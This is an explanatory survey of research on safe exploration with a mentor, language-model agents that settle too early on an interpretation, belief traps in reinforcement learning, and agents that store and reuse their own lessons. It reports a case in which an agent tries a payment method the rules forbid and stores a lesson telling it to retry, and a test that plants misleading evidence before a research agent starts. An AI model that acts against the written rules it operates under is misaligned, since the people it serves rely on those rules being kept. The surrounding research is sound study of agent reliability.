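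This differs from asking only when the classifier is unsure. The random questions serve as an audit because they do not depend on what the agent believes, and the distance check does not use the agent's confidence either. The check compares a situation only with those in which the mentor took the same action, so a robot that proposes to cross a floor cannot treat that floor as familiar just because the mentor once went round a similar one.

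### Earning reward as well as surviving

A robot that never leaves its charger avoids every fall but delivers nothing. Plaut and colleagues (2025) therefore extended the result to environments where actions can have permanent effects and the agent is also supposed to earn reward. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned in a separate run from the same starting point. An agent that goes to hell when the mentor would have gone to heaven now has a regret of T − 1, however well it acts there.

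They split the regret into the part that comes from reaching worse states than the mentor would have, and the part that comes from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the states the agent did reach. To limit the first part, they apply local generalisation to the chances of moving to each next state, so that copying the mentor's action from a similar state leads to similar states. They then show that if an agent's total added risk is at most R in every problem of the earlier kind, its regret in reward is at most (T + 1) · R. Since R shrinks towards zero, the average regret per step does too, without a new algorithm.

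Ignoring logarithmic and constant factors, the number of questions and the reward lost are both at most of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. For a million steps, this formula gives about 32,000 questions (3% of steps) if n = 1, and about 530,000 (53%) if n = 10. A camera image has far more than ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, but expect that starting with recorded data would considerably reduce the number of questions.

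### Earlier agents that reason with Bayes' rule

Before these results, researchers mostly combined a mentor with Bayesian beliefs about the world. Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and how an adviser behaves in it. The agent regularly samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. It takes an action only if the adviser might take that action in the same situation under every hypothesis the agent has not yet discarded. Otherwise, it lets the adviser act and learns from the result.

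This is safe because Kosoy assumes that the adviser never enters a trap, so any action the adviser might take is also safe for the agent. The adviser must also choose the best long-term action with at least some small probability, but it can otherwise be quite poor, and the agent can learn to do much better. By contrast, Plaut and colleagues only guarantee that the agent will perform nearly as well as the mentor. Kosoy's agent discards hypotheses that become very improbable, so there is some risk that it discards the true one.

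*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of hypotheses. A 95% pessimistic agent collects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until they cover more than 95% of its belief. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It lets the mentor decide if the modelled mentor would do better in that world than the agent's own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin.

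Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking goes to zero and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. For example, if nobody has ever blocked the hospital's fire exit, the robot would probably not be the first to do so, even if its designers never thought of fire exits. The protection ends once the mentor has blocked the exit, because there is then a precedent.

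Their theorem requires only that the agent give the true world some probability, however small. A dogmatic prior like the one that trapped AIXI could therefore delay this agent for a long time, but could not keep it below the mentor's level for ever. This result is compatible with the impossibility theorem because Cohen and Hutter fix the world before considering longer and longer runs, whereas the impossibility theorem allows the world to be more complicated when the run is longer.

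The main drawback of both methods is how much computation they need. Cohen and Hutter describe theirs as intractable, and Kosoy's is feasible only because the numbers of hypotheses, states and actions are finite. Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian beliefs for this reason, but they have to assume that the agent can measure how similar two situations are.

Liaw and Plaut (2026), whose work Plaut summarises, removed the mentor instead. Their agent can always abstain by switching to a safe policy that gets zero reward. It explores only situations close to those it trained on, where a mistake can do only limited harm, and explores further from them when it will run for longer. Its average regret goes to zero if rewards change gradually with the distance between situations and the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The agent also needs a reliable measure of how unfamiliar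 a situation is.

### When wet floors look like dry ones

Suppose the delivery robot uses the algorithm from Plaut and colleagues. The mentor crosses a dry shiny floor but goes round a wet one. If the robot crosses the wet floor, its chance of avoiding a catastrophe drops from 1 to 0.8. If the robot's encoding puts the two floors 0.01 apart, local generalisation holds only if L is at least 0.2/0.01 = 20.

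The theorem allows any finite L, but with a value this large, its guarantee may take effect too late to matter. In the 2025 version, the robot asks when the nearest suitable case is more than T^(−1/(n+1)) away. In one dimension, this distance falls below 0.01 for runs of more than 10,000 steps. In ten dimensions, that takes more than 10²² steps. On any shorter run, the wet floor would count as familiar under the distance check.

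If the encoding does not distinguish wet floors from dry ones, no value of L is large enough. The robot cannot represent the mentor's policy, because any rule based on the encoding has to treat both floors alike. Random questions would still cover wet floors, but the most the robot could learn from the answers is to avoid every shiny floor.

Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray are almost the same size but the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm. They reply that a better encoding would put these spots far apart. This is true, but whoever builds or trains the encoding would already need some information about the jump. They add that the agent does not need the encoding itself, only some way of detecting unfamiliar situations. They also say that their algorithm needs this detection to be perfect, and that this remains a major open problem.

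Results on CoinRun suggest how far current methods are from this. Trinh and colleagues tried a detector trained to recognise observations unlike those in the original levels. When the detector used the agent's internal representation, the agent asked for help throughout the level, with no apparent connection to the coin, and did about as well as if it had asked at random. When the detector used the raw picture, the agent did only slightly better than with simple measures of uncertainty, possibly because the coin covers so few pixels. These are small networks in one game, but noticing a coin in an unusual place is also much easier than noticing every danger in a hospital.

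### A race between audit and accident

If the robot can't recognise wet floors as unfamiliar, it depends on its random questions to correct its rule. Suppose it asks the operator about a random share a of the crossings it is confident about, and one answer about a wet floor is enough to correct the rule. The robot can represent wetness but has not yet learned that wetness matters.

Each time the robot comes to a wet floor, it asks with probability a and learns the truth. Otherwise it crosses and falls with a probability of 20%, so the chance of a fall is 0.2(1 − a). If neither happens, the situation repeats at the next wet floor. The probability that the correction comes before the fall is therefore

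a / (a + 0.2(1 − a))

If the robot asks about a = 2% of the crossings it is confident about, its chance of learning in time is 0.02/0.216, or about 9%. To raise that chance to 90%, it would have to ask at roughly 64% of them. If it needed three such answers rather than one, even asking at that rate would give it only a 0.9³ ≈ 73% chance of learning in time.

The share of trips on which the floor is wet does not appear in the formula because it affects questions and falls equally. Rarer wet floors only delay the point at which the robot either learns or falls. With a = 2% and wet floors on 1% of trips, the robot has about an 80% chance of falling within 1,000 trips, compared with 86% if it never asks. With wet floors on only 0.1% of trips, the chance drops to about 18%, mostly because the robot meets fewer of them. If it runs long enough, it still has a 91% chance of falling before it learns.

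Lowering h, the chance of harm on each wet crossing, helps much more. The odds of a correction before a fall are a to h(1 − a).

| Chance of a fall on each wet crossing | Chance that a 2% audit comes first | Audit needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 64% |
| 1% | 67% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 0.9% |

The positive theorem relies on this effect. For a million steps in one dimension, the 2025 algorithm queries at random on about 3% of steps and treats a case as familiar only within a distance of 0.001. With L = 1, a mistake in a familiar case then adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If one answer were enough to correct the error, it would come before the catastrophe about 97% of the time. The robot's audit comes too late because each of the robot's mistakes is 200 times as dangerous as this 0.1-point limit.

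Asking early can also help. If the robot asks about each of its first 230 shiny floors, it takes no risk on those floors and has a 90% chance of finding at least one that is wet. This requires 230 questions in total, whereas a constant audit of 64% requires about 640 for every 1,000 trips for as long as it continues. But the number of early questions needed depends on how rare the danger is. If 0.1% of floors are wet, the robot needs about 2,300 questions for the same 90% chance, and it cannot know in advance which figure applies.

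How much an audit helps also depends on how often mistakes are irreversible. If only one fall in twenty destroys the robot and any other fall corrects its rule, the robot has a 95% chance of learning in time without asking any questions. A 2% audit raises that chance by less than one percentage point.

Warnings work similarly. Suppose that on 40% of wet crossings the robot slips but stays upright, and that it treats a slip as proof that its rule is wrong. Without an audit, it has a 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2) ≈ 67% chance of learning this before it falls. But the robot described earlier would learn nothing from a slip, because it counts any crossing without a fall as safe.

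Plaut lists learning from near misses as an open problem. Coming within inches of another vehicle does no damage, but it clearly shows that something dangerous happened. Local generalisation handles these cases poorly, because a near miss and a collision are almost the same situation but only the collision is a catastrophe.

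## Language-model agents that keep their first interpretation

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text, and the text it is given to continue is called its context. An agent built on such a model works in a loop. It writes down a thought, takes an action such as searching the web or asking the user a question, reads the result, and continues from a context that now includes all three. The model's weights normally stay fixed throughout. During the task, the agent learns a working picture of the situation, which disappears when the task ends unless the agent stores notes for later.

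Suppose Alice asks an agent to plan a week in San José, meaning the capital of Costa Rica. The agent writes that she is going to San José in California, which fits everything she has told it. It searches for hotels and car hire in California and finds plenty. These results seem to confirm the assumption, but they would look the same if it were wrong. When Alice adds that she wants to walk in the rainforest, the agent recommends the redwoods on the Californian coast. It has relied on its first assumption both to choose its searches and to interpret a remark that should have led it to correct that assumption.

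Premature commitment occurs when an agent settles on an interpretation or plan before gathering the evidence that could change it. An agent that does not detect the ambiguity has no reason to ask the one question at the start that would prevent the error.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Users often leave out details at first and supply them later, and a model can guess the missing details in the meantime. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took complete instructions for tasks such as maths problems, database queries and short programs, and split each one into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. Over more than 200,000 simulated conversations on six kinds of task, the models performed 39% worse on average than when they got the whole instruction in one message.

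The rewording explains little of this drop in performance, because the models did nearly as well with all the pieces in a single message as with the original instruction. Mainly, the models became less reliable. Their good runs got only slightly worse, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models often made assumptions in early turns, attempted a full solution too soon and then relied on it too heavily.

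Those models date from early 2025 or before. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) report more recent scores on the same benchmark in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*. With the benchmark's usual simulated user, GPT-5.4 scored 89.9% on maths, 65.2% on database queries and 52.6% on tasks that call software functions. There are no matching scores for complete instructions, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the 39% loss remains.

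A recent model's success still depends on how the user communicates. Xie and colleagues searched automatically for styles of user behaviour that cause failures but leave the task solvable. With the worst style they found for each kind of task, the three scores fell to 56.2%, 50.4% and 40.0%. Early assumptions may have caused some of these failures, but the scores alone are not enough to distinguish those from failures with other causes.

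### Measuring when an agent settles

It is hard to tell from a single run when an agent settled on an interpretation, because a coherent series of steps looks much the same whether or not other evidence could still have changed the agent's course. Mehta and Datta (2026) therefore compared repeated runs in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*. They had Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, attempt 100 questions from the HotpotQA benchmark ten times each, with some randomness in its choices. HotpotQA questions often need facts from several articles.

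At each step, the researchers recorded the network's hidden state, a list of 8,192 numbers it computes as it reads its context. They then measured how similar these states were across runs of the same question. If the states are similar by the fourth step, the agent appears to have settled into one way of handling the question. To test this, they checked whether the runs for such questions were also more similar in length.

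Greater similarity went with less variation in length, but the link was modest. The correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounted for about 12% of the differences in variation. The correlation was −0.65 in Qwen-2.5-72B and −0.36 in the smaller Phi-3. On 50 questions from a second benchmark, StrategyQA, the correlation for Llama reached −0.83 at the third step.

Most of the link between hidden states and variation in length on HotpotQA arises because runs that read the same documents end up in similar states. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted variation in length better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. Once Mehta and Datta controlled for that similarity, the hidden states did not detectably improve the prediction. The link was also absent on the harder half of the questions.

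The measure does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Similarity averaged 0.90 on questions the agent usually got right and 0.93 on those where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference easily explained by chance. Even this comparison is uncertain, because some of the "wrong" answers were probably right ones in different words. The agent's accuracy was 70% under the scoring used for the comparison, but 92% under a more lenient method in a later experiment with the same model and benchmark.

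Mehta and Datta also tried telling the agent, at the third step, to commit to a strategy. Its runs varied 28% less than when they inserted neutral text of the same length, but its answers were no more accurate. Nobody in these experiments offered the agent a correction that it then ignored, so the experiments measure how early an agent settles but not whether it settles too early. They could still help to decide where more work is needed, because a monitor could use three unfinished runs to rank a variable question above a stable one about 81% of the time.

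### Choosing a partner

Premature commitment is easier to identify when the experimenter knows the best choice. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent delegated simple sums to one of two partners. Partner A answered correctly 60% of the time and partner B 50%, but the agent did not know these rates. Before each choice, it saw how often it had asked each partner and how often each had been right. It was also told that a partner with few attempts might be underexplored.

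Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each completed 30 runs of 50 rounds. All three tended to pick one partner within the first few rounds and stay with it, so most runs ended with either nearly 50 choices of A or nearly none. In many runs the agent settled on B. UCB1, the standard optimistic algorithm, mostly chose A but still tried B occasionally.

Ending up with the wrong partner is only weak evidence of failure when the two are this close, because B would still have the better record about one time in five after 25 trials of each. It is stronger evidence that the agents stopped comparing the partners so soon, much as a greedy learner does. When A was right only 10% of the time and B 50%, Qwen still gave A nearly all the sums in many runs. GPT-5 explored more than the other two models, but it also often settled almost completely on one partner.

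Choi and colleagues then tested whether the model was unwilling to explore or unable to work out when it should. They used Qwen with two partners, one right 60% of the time and the other 40%, and counted a run as locked in if the agent mostly chose the worse partner in the last ten rounds.

| How the agent chose | Runs locked in to the worse partner |
|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 50.0% |
| Instructions with the UCB formula | 23.3% |
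| UCB scores from an external calculator | 0% |
| UCB1 alone, without the language model | 0% |

The model explored well when it received the scores, so for this small model much of the difficulty lay in carrying out the calculation.

A similar pattern appeared in harder tasks. Choi and colleagues had four different models consult each other about graduate-level science questions and told them to balance exploring with using what they had learned. GPT-5 consulted Qwen2.5-7B, a far weaker model, in 294 of 297 interactions. In another task, ten agents each held one passage of text, and only two passages were relevant to the question. Agents that chose their own partners had higher regret than agents that chose at random.

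The proposed remedy, MACE, uses a formula to choose a partner. It estimates how useful each partner will be from features such as how much that partner's answer differs from the agent's own, and adds a bonus for partners it has little data on in the current kind of situation. MACE had lower regret than random choice in both tasks, but while it learns, it needs the correct answers to score each exchange.

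### When training discourages good questions

Training can also make an agent commit to its first interpretation. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning with a single reward at the end of a task, so the training algorithm has to estimate which earlier steps contributed to that reward. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses how this can go wrong when an agent must ask questions to find a hidden answer.

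They measure how far the agent is from the truth by

Ψ = −log b

where b is the probability the agent gives to the right answer. Ψ is 0 when the agent is certain of the right answer, about 0.7 when b is 50% and about 4.6 when b is 1%. A perfect reasoner would update b by Bayes' rule after each reply, but a language model does this imperfectly. Zou and colleagues assume that, once Ψ is large enough, the expected error in each update grows at least in proportion to Ψ.

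A single reply can bring the agent only a limited amount closer to the truth, so beyond some value of Ψ, the damage from faulty updating outweighs the gain from new replies, and the agent on average stops making progress. Zou and colleagues call this a belief trap. The result depends heavily on the assumption about errors, but the errors they measured in two sizes of Qwen-2.5 on one task did fit that assumption.

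The trap also affects what the agent learns from the run. A common training method credits each step with the sum of the changes in the agent's estimated chance of success from that step onward, often with little discounting. Suppose a good first question raises that estimate from 50% to 70%. The agent then gets confused, and its next ten steps lower the estimate by an average of 3 points each. Leaving aside the final reward, the changes add up to 20 − 30 = −10 points. Training therefore makes the good question less likely next time, even though the later steps caused the loss.

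With almost no discounting, Zou and colleagues prove that a step's expected credit is negative if

d > Δ / L

where d is the average loss in estimated value per step in the trap, Δ is the number of steps from the one being credited to the start of the trap, and L is the number of steps spent in it. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For the question in the example it requires a trap of at least 34 steps, because the proof allows for the most that a useful step could ever be worth. With the actual gain of 20 points, seven steps are enough.

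One remedy, called T³, ends a training run early when the agent appears to have stopped making progress. If the agent has to guess a hidden number, for instance, T³ ends the run at the first guess that contradicts an earlier reply. In a puzzle about identifying hidden electronic circuits, it ends the run after three turns that rule out no more candidates. Stopping early keeps the unproductive later steps from reducing the credit given to the useful early ones.

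Zou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with three standard algorithms, PPO, GRPO and GSPO. The table gives success rates in per cent, without T³ and then with it.

| Task | PPO | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify hidden circuits | 61.7 → 77.8 | 79.3 → 81.3 | 77.7 → 81.0 |
| Guess a hidden number | 91.6 → 94.0 | 61.3 → 91.4 | 96.1 → 99.7 |
| Estimate a user's film preferences | 42.0 → 49.0 | 51.7 → 52.3 | 59.0 → 62.0 |
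| Recommend a new film | 24.3 → 38.0 | 12.0 → 32.7 | 14.7 → 55.7 |

The gains range from less than a point to 41 points. Before any training, the model scored 27.7% at recommending films. Each of the three algorithms lowered that score when used alone and raised it when used with T³.

Some of the benefit comes from simply ending runs early, whether or not the agent is trapped. In the circuit task with PPO, giving each run a 10% chance of ending at every step raised the score from 61.7% to 69.0%, almost half of the gain from T³. Raising that chance to 50% reduced the score to 13.2%, because most runs ended before the agent had learned much. T³ also requires a measure of progress for each task. For the film tasks, Zou and colleagues compared the agent's estimates with the user's true preferences, which are rarely available outside a simulation.

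### Weak questions and weak beliefs

An agent has to ask informative questions and use the replies well. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, found that weakness in one of these skills can prevent training from improving the other. If an agent ignores the replies, good questions earn no more reward than poor ones, so training does not favour them. If it asks only poor questions, it gets few useful replies to learn how to update its beliefs from.

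Training Qwen-2.5-7B raised its reward on a medical task, in which the agent questions a simulated patient before choosing among possible answers, but did not make its questions more informative. To test the link between asking questions and updating beliefs, the researchers kept the questions and replies fixed and had a stronger method update the beliefs. The informativeness of the questions then predicted the reward much better than it did with the agent's own updates.

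Another test replaced every reply from the patient with "Unknown". This lowered the agent's accuracy from 41.25% to 30.5% before training, but only from 61% to 55.5% after training. The trained agent did better without the patient's replies than the untrained agent did with them. It had mostly improved at guessing from the initial case description. It also kept to its first judgement more often, with its consistency score rising from 78.7 to 92.8.

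Their theorem describes how slowly an agent can leave this state. Let I be how much a perfect reasoner would learn from the agent's questions, and C how much of what the agent learns it actually turns into belief in the right answer. When both are low, one training step of size η can improve them by at most about

ηαC for I, and η(β₁I + β₂C) for C

where α, β₁ and β₂ are constants. If I and C are both close to zero, both limits are too. The theorem does not show that the agent is stuck for ever. The minimum number of training steps it needs to escape grows only with the logarithm of how low it starts, so the case for lasting lock-in rests mainly on the experiments.

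The proposed remedy, AREW, labels each step as good or bad during training. A question is good if the reply contained something new, and a belief update is good if the agent's confidence in the correct answer rose. Good steps gain credit and bad ones lose some. If a run has two good questions and four bad ones, each good one gains 1/2 and each bad one loses 1/4, both multiplied by a chosen strength, so the total credit for the run stays the same.

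With PPO, this raised Qwen's score from 50.5% to 61.3% on the medical task and from 21.3% to 42.3% on a hard set of troubleshooting problems. The largest gains came in one version of a task about inferring a user's preferences, where Qwen rose from 18.3% to 80.3% and Llama-3.1-8B from 11.0% to 77.7%. Other gains were often much smaller, as little as 3.7 points for Qwen on the easier troubleshooting problems.

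It is less clear how much of this comes from the marks themselves. Zou and colleagues flipped a random share of the marks to test how well the method tolerates mistakes. In the preference task where Qwen had reached 80.3%, flipping 10% of the marks reduced its score to 40.0%, but flipping 20% reduced it only to 65.0%. Flipping half of them leaves the marks with no information, yet Qwen still scored 30.3%, above the 18.3% it got without the method. These uneven results suggest that scores vary a good deal between training runs.

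### Withdrawing a conclusion and what depends on it

T³ and AREW both require retraining the model. Another approach leaves the model unchanged and records its conclusions outside it. If the agent has assumed that Alice is going to California and she then says she is flying to Central America, it has to correct the destination and everything that depends on it, such as the hotel, car hire and draft itinerary, but not her travel dates. If it corrects only the destination, it may keep using a budget based on Californian prices.

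Programs have kept such records since the 1970s. Stallman and Sussman (1977) built a program that analysed electronic circuits by making assumptions and recording which conclusions depended on each one. When it reached a contradiction, it could trace the problem to the assumptions responsible and revisit those instead of starting again. Doyle's *A truth maintenance system* (1979) turned this into a general method, in which a program stores every belief with its justification and withdraws the belief when the justification fails.

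*DeepRewind* applies the idea to agents that research a question on the web and write a report. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPREWIND*, represent the agent's work as a network of sources, evidence, claims, hypotheses, plans and pieces of the draft, with links that record what supports, contradicts or depends on what. Their system also tries to prevent bad commitments, which truth maintenance did not. Before the agent accepts a conclusion, a language model predicts how it would change the network, and the system calculates a risk:

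risk = (κ + λ + γ)/3 × (1 − c)

Here κ is how much the conclusion narrows the set of remaining hypotheses, λ is the share of evidence about the claim that contradicts it, γ is how hard the conclusion would be to undo later, and c is the estimated chance that future steps would reveal a contradiction. All four lie between 0 and 1. The system blocks the conclusion if the risk is above 0.35. It also blocks any claim on which the evidence is closely balanced.

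Suppose the agent is about to conclude that Alice means California, with κ = 0.9, λ = 0.3 and γ = 0.6. If the chance of discovering a mistake later is 50%, the risk is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and the agent may go ahead. If the chance is only 20%, the risk is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and the agent must gather more evidence first. The rule is therefore strictest about conclusions that later work is unlikely to test, which are the most likely to lead to lock-in.

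The system withdraws a conclusion the agent has accepted if strong contrary evidence later lowers belief in it below 50%. It marks the plans and drafts that depended on the conclusion as out of date, and keeps any findings that have independent support.

Abaskohi and colleagues tested this on two sets of 100 research tasks with four models. With the system, reports covered an average of 3.6 percentage points more of the insights on a reference list. Coverage by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the four, rose from 36.5% to 40.3% on one set. The system also made runs 14% slower.

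Experiments with GPT-4o measured how often evidence found later in the run overturned a conclusion the agent had accepted, and tested the system's two main parts separately. The last column gives the share of reference insights found on one of the task sets.

| Version | Conclusions later overturned | Insights found |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 31.7% | 16.2% |
| Withdrawal only | 31.2% | 17.8% |
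| Blocking only | 14.5% | 19.0% |
| Both | 13.1% | 19.6% |

Blocking accounts for most of the improvement. Withdrawal can do little to lower the first figure, because an overturned conclusion still counts towards it after the system has repaired the damage. Withdrawal did, however, help the agent find somewhat more.

The first figure also misses the worst cases. An agent that never looks for contrary evidence will never find any, so its conclusions won't count as overturned, however wrong they are. Withdrawal has the same weakness because it starts only when contrary evidence arrives. In the San José example, a search for Californian hotels would never trigger it.

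Abaskohi and colleagues tested *DeepRewind* by planting misleading evidence before the agent began. When this evidence contradicted the claim under investigation, the original agent avoided adopting the planted position without independent support in 38.2% of runs, compared with 76.0% for *DeepRewind*. But the researchers did not check the language model's predictions against known correct values. *DeepRewind* also relies on automatic extraction of the links between conclusions. If the extraction misses a link, the draft may keep a statement that is no longer supported.

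### Wrong conclusions that agents did correct

Agents often correct themselves in tasks where a wrong belief soon hinders them. The best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded people thinking aloud as they played 25 of these games and compared these recordings with published records of language-model agents playing the same games.

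In 119 successful runs, the agents accepted 593 wrong conclusions about the rules and later corrected 451, or 76%. Their plans failed 822 times, and they recovered from 728 of those failures. The people, in 144 successful games, voiced only 15 wrong conclusions and corrected 11.

The two totals are hard to compare because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the agents wrote out their reasoning, code and notes as explicit claims, whereas people do not say everything they think. The agents' figure of about five wrong conclusions per run may reflect how much they write as well as how often they err. The correction rates of 76% and 73% are close, but the human rate is based on only 15 cases.

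All 119 runs ended in success, so they exclude any agent that held on to a fatal mistake. This selection may have removed only a few runs, since the five setups named in the study would have produced 125 runs if each had played every game once. The recovery figures also exclude a larger group, all 100 runs by models that played without specialised software.

That software, known as a harness, may explain much of the recovery. One harness stores what the agent has seen so that the agent can look it up later. Another has the agent write its understanding of the game as a runnable program, and a third tests hypotheses and checks them against replays of earlier play. An agent with such tools can discover that its rule conflicts with its earlier moves, even if it no longer chooses actions that would test the rule.

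The games also make mistakes hard to ignore. Each move has a visible result, and a player can reset the level after a mistake. Later levels reuse or recombine earlier rules, so a wrong belief about an important rule tends to block progress. The 142 conclusions that agents never corrected evidently did not stop them from winning. A research agent can finish a report based on a wrong interpretation, and a travel-booking agent can book a hotel in the wrong country, without the mistake blocking their progress.

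## Agents that store and reuse their own conclusions

An agent's wrong guess about San José normally disappears when the task ends. If the agent keeps notes from one task to the next, the guess can also affect its work for other travellers. An agent with this kind of persistent memory usually works in a cycle:

1. It carries out a task and records its actions and their results.
2. A language model, often the same one, summarises the record as a lesson, such as "ask which country the traveller means".
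3. The agent stores the lesson.
4. When a similar task comes up, the agent retrieves the lesson and adds it to its context.
5. It acts on the lesson and records the results, and the cycle starts again.

When an agent stores and reuses its own conclusions, its behaviour can improve while the model's weights stay fixed, so researchers call this memory-based self-improvement. The agent's beliefs affect its data by influencing both what it does and how it later explains what happened.

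### How a wrong lesson gathers support

*Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-confirmation trap, in which an agent makes a mistake and stores a lesson that endorses or excuses it. In the paper's example, the rules forbid using a travel certificate to pay for a reservation change. An agent tries it anyway, and the payment fails. The agent blames the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and try again, so its lesson still recommends the forbidden payment.

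The error could spread to later requests. Suppose the next customer also holds a certificate and wants to change a flight. The agent retrieves its lesson, rearranges the steps and tries the certificate, and the payment fails again. This ought to count against the lesson, but the agent can conclude that it picked the wrong order. Four steps can go in 24 different orders, so it could fail 23 times and still have one left to try. Like the overconfident manager who blamed his team, the agent keeps revising its belief about the order when it should doubt the lesson.

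Suppose the customer gives up on the certificate and pays by credit card. The change goes through, and the record shows a rearranged attempt followed by a success. A summary may well attribute the success to the new order, and the agent would then store a second lesson that agrees with the first. When a third customer makes a request, the agent retrieves both lessons, which seem to support each other although they come from the same mistake.

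Zhu and colleagues measured how often stored lessons present an error as correct. They used the retail part of τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service under written rules, and chose tasks with at least one failed attempt. Three people compared each lesson with the record it was based on, without knowing which method had produced the lesson.

| How the system produced its lessons | Lessons that endorsed an error |
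|---|---|
| One attempt, summarised by the model that made it | 22% |
| One attempt, which the model first judged a success or a failure | 16% |
| Four attempts by one model, compared with each other | 11% |
| Four attempts by two models, with a separate author and two reviewers | 5% |

An accurate note that a payment failed does not count as a trap, and neither does an error that first appears in the summary. Zhu and colleagues do not report the number of lessons, so the margin of error is unknown. Because every task had a failed attempt, the rates may be lower in ordinary use.

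They also tested whether these lessons affect behaviour. They took new tasks for which the agent would normally retrieve such a lesson, and ran the agent 60 times under each of three conditions. With the original lesson, the agent repeated the error in 50% of runs and completed the task in 40%. Without the lesson, it repeated the error in 30% and completed the task in 55%. With a corrected lesson, the figures were 20% and 65%. The lesson was therefore not the only cause of the error, but correcting it helped more than removing it.

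### What independent review changes

In the method with the 5% rate, two different models each attempt the task twice. A third model compares the four records and proposes one to three lessons. The first two models then vote separately on each lesson, and the system stores it only if both approve.

Of every 100 proposed lessons, 80 were right and 20 were wrong. Together, the two reviewers kept about 66 of the right ones and 2 of the wrong ones. Alone, one reviewer would have approved 40% of the wrong lessons and the other 32%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would approve about 0.40 × 0.32 ≈ 13% of the wrong lessons. The actual figure was 12%, which suggests that the two models mostly made different mistakes. If they had shared a misconception, their agreement would have been much weaker evidence that a lesson was right, as with the committee of pump classifiers that all learned from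 the same few labels.

The vote itself added little to the agent's performance, raising success on retail tasks the agent had seen before from 87.1% to 88.6%. Adding a similar vote to the method that compares four attempts by one model raised its score only from 86.0% to 86.4%. The reviewers did not try out the lessons, so they could only check them against past attempts.

On tasks not used to build the memory, the full method averaged 85.1% across three kinds of customer service, compared with 76.4% for an agent with no memory. An agent that simply summarised its own single attempts scored 76.5%, so its lessons barely helped on new tasks.

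### When more memory makes an agent worse

An agent can store its raw records, the lessons it draws from them, or both. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compares these options using three models and three text-based benchmarks covering household chores, online shopping and science experiments. Each agent updated its memory over ten rounds and then attempted new tasks. The table gives averages over the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

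| What the agent kept | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Raw records | 53.5% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Raw records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Raw records, plus temporary guidance that it discarded after each task | 59.9% |

On average, agents did better with stored lessons than with no memory. But in seven of the nine combinations, agents that kept both records and lessons did worse than agents that kept only records. The most successful agents chose, for each task, whether to use old records directly or to have a model write guidance from them.

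To isolate the effect of storage, Wang and colleagues compared agents that stored this guidance with agents that discarded it. The agents that discarded it did better in all four tests, by 3 to 28 points. The largest difference was for Llama-4-Scout on household chores, where the agent succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it stored it. With no memory, the same model succeeded 29.3% of the time.

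Accurate lessons can help considerably. When Wang and colleagues gave an agent carefully prepared skills for 30 tasks involving everyday apps, its success rate rose from 23% to 40%. With deliberately wrong versions of the same skills, the rate was 20%, only one task below the original 23%.

Filtering lessons for quality gave mixed results. On the shopping benchmark, having GPT-5.5 check each lesson before storage raised a lesson-based agent's success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%. When Wang and colleagues added the approved lessons to an agent that already wrote temporary guidance, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%.

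The number of lessons an agent retrieves can also affect its performance. Zhu and colleagues' agent scored 78.1% with no lessons. With lessons from the single-attempt method that judges success or failure, it scored 82.5% with one, 81.0% with two and 79.3% with three. When the lessons were independently reviewed, its score rose with each one added, from 86.0% with one to 88.6% with three. Zhu and colleagues did not separate the effect of wrong advice from that of merely irrelevant advice.

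### Lessons that reach too far

A lesson can be right about the task it came from and wrong elsewhere. Suppose an airline accepts travel certificates for new bookings but not for changes. The lesson "Never pay with a travel certificate" would be correct for the customer whose change prompted it, but would cause mistakes with customers making new bookings.

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, tested an agent's free-form lessons on four groups of tasks: those close to the original, related tasks where the lesson should help, tasks that only looked similar, and tasks the agent could already do. Many lessons that helped with the related tasks also hurt performance on the look-alikes. Broad, vague lessons hurt performance substantially more than specific ones, both on look-alikes and on tasks the agent had previously solved.

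The damage grew as the agent stored more lessons, especially when it selected them by how much they improved results on the original task. Like a greedy learner, this selection rule gives no weight to cases outside the agent's recent experience. Many of the harmful lessons contained a valid rule, though, and limiting where the agent applied them could reduce the harm while keeping the benefit.

### Errors that return in new summaries

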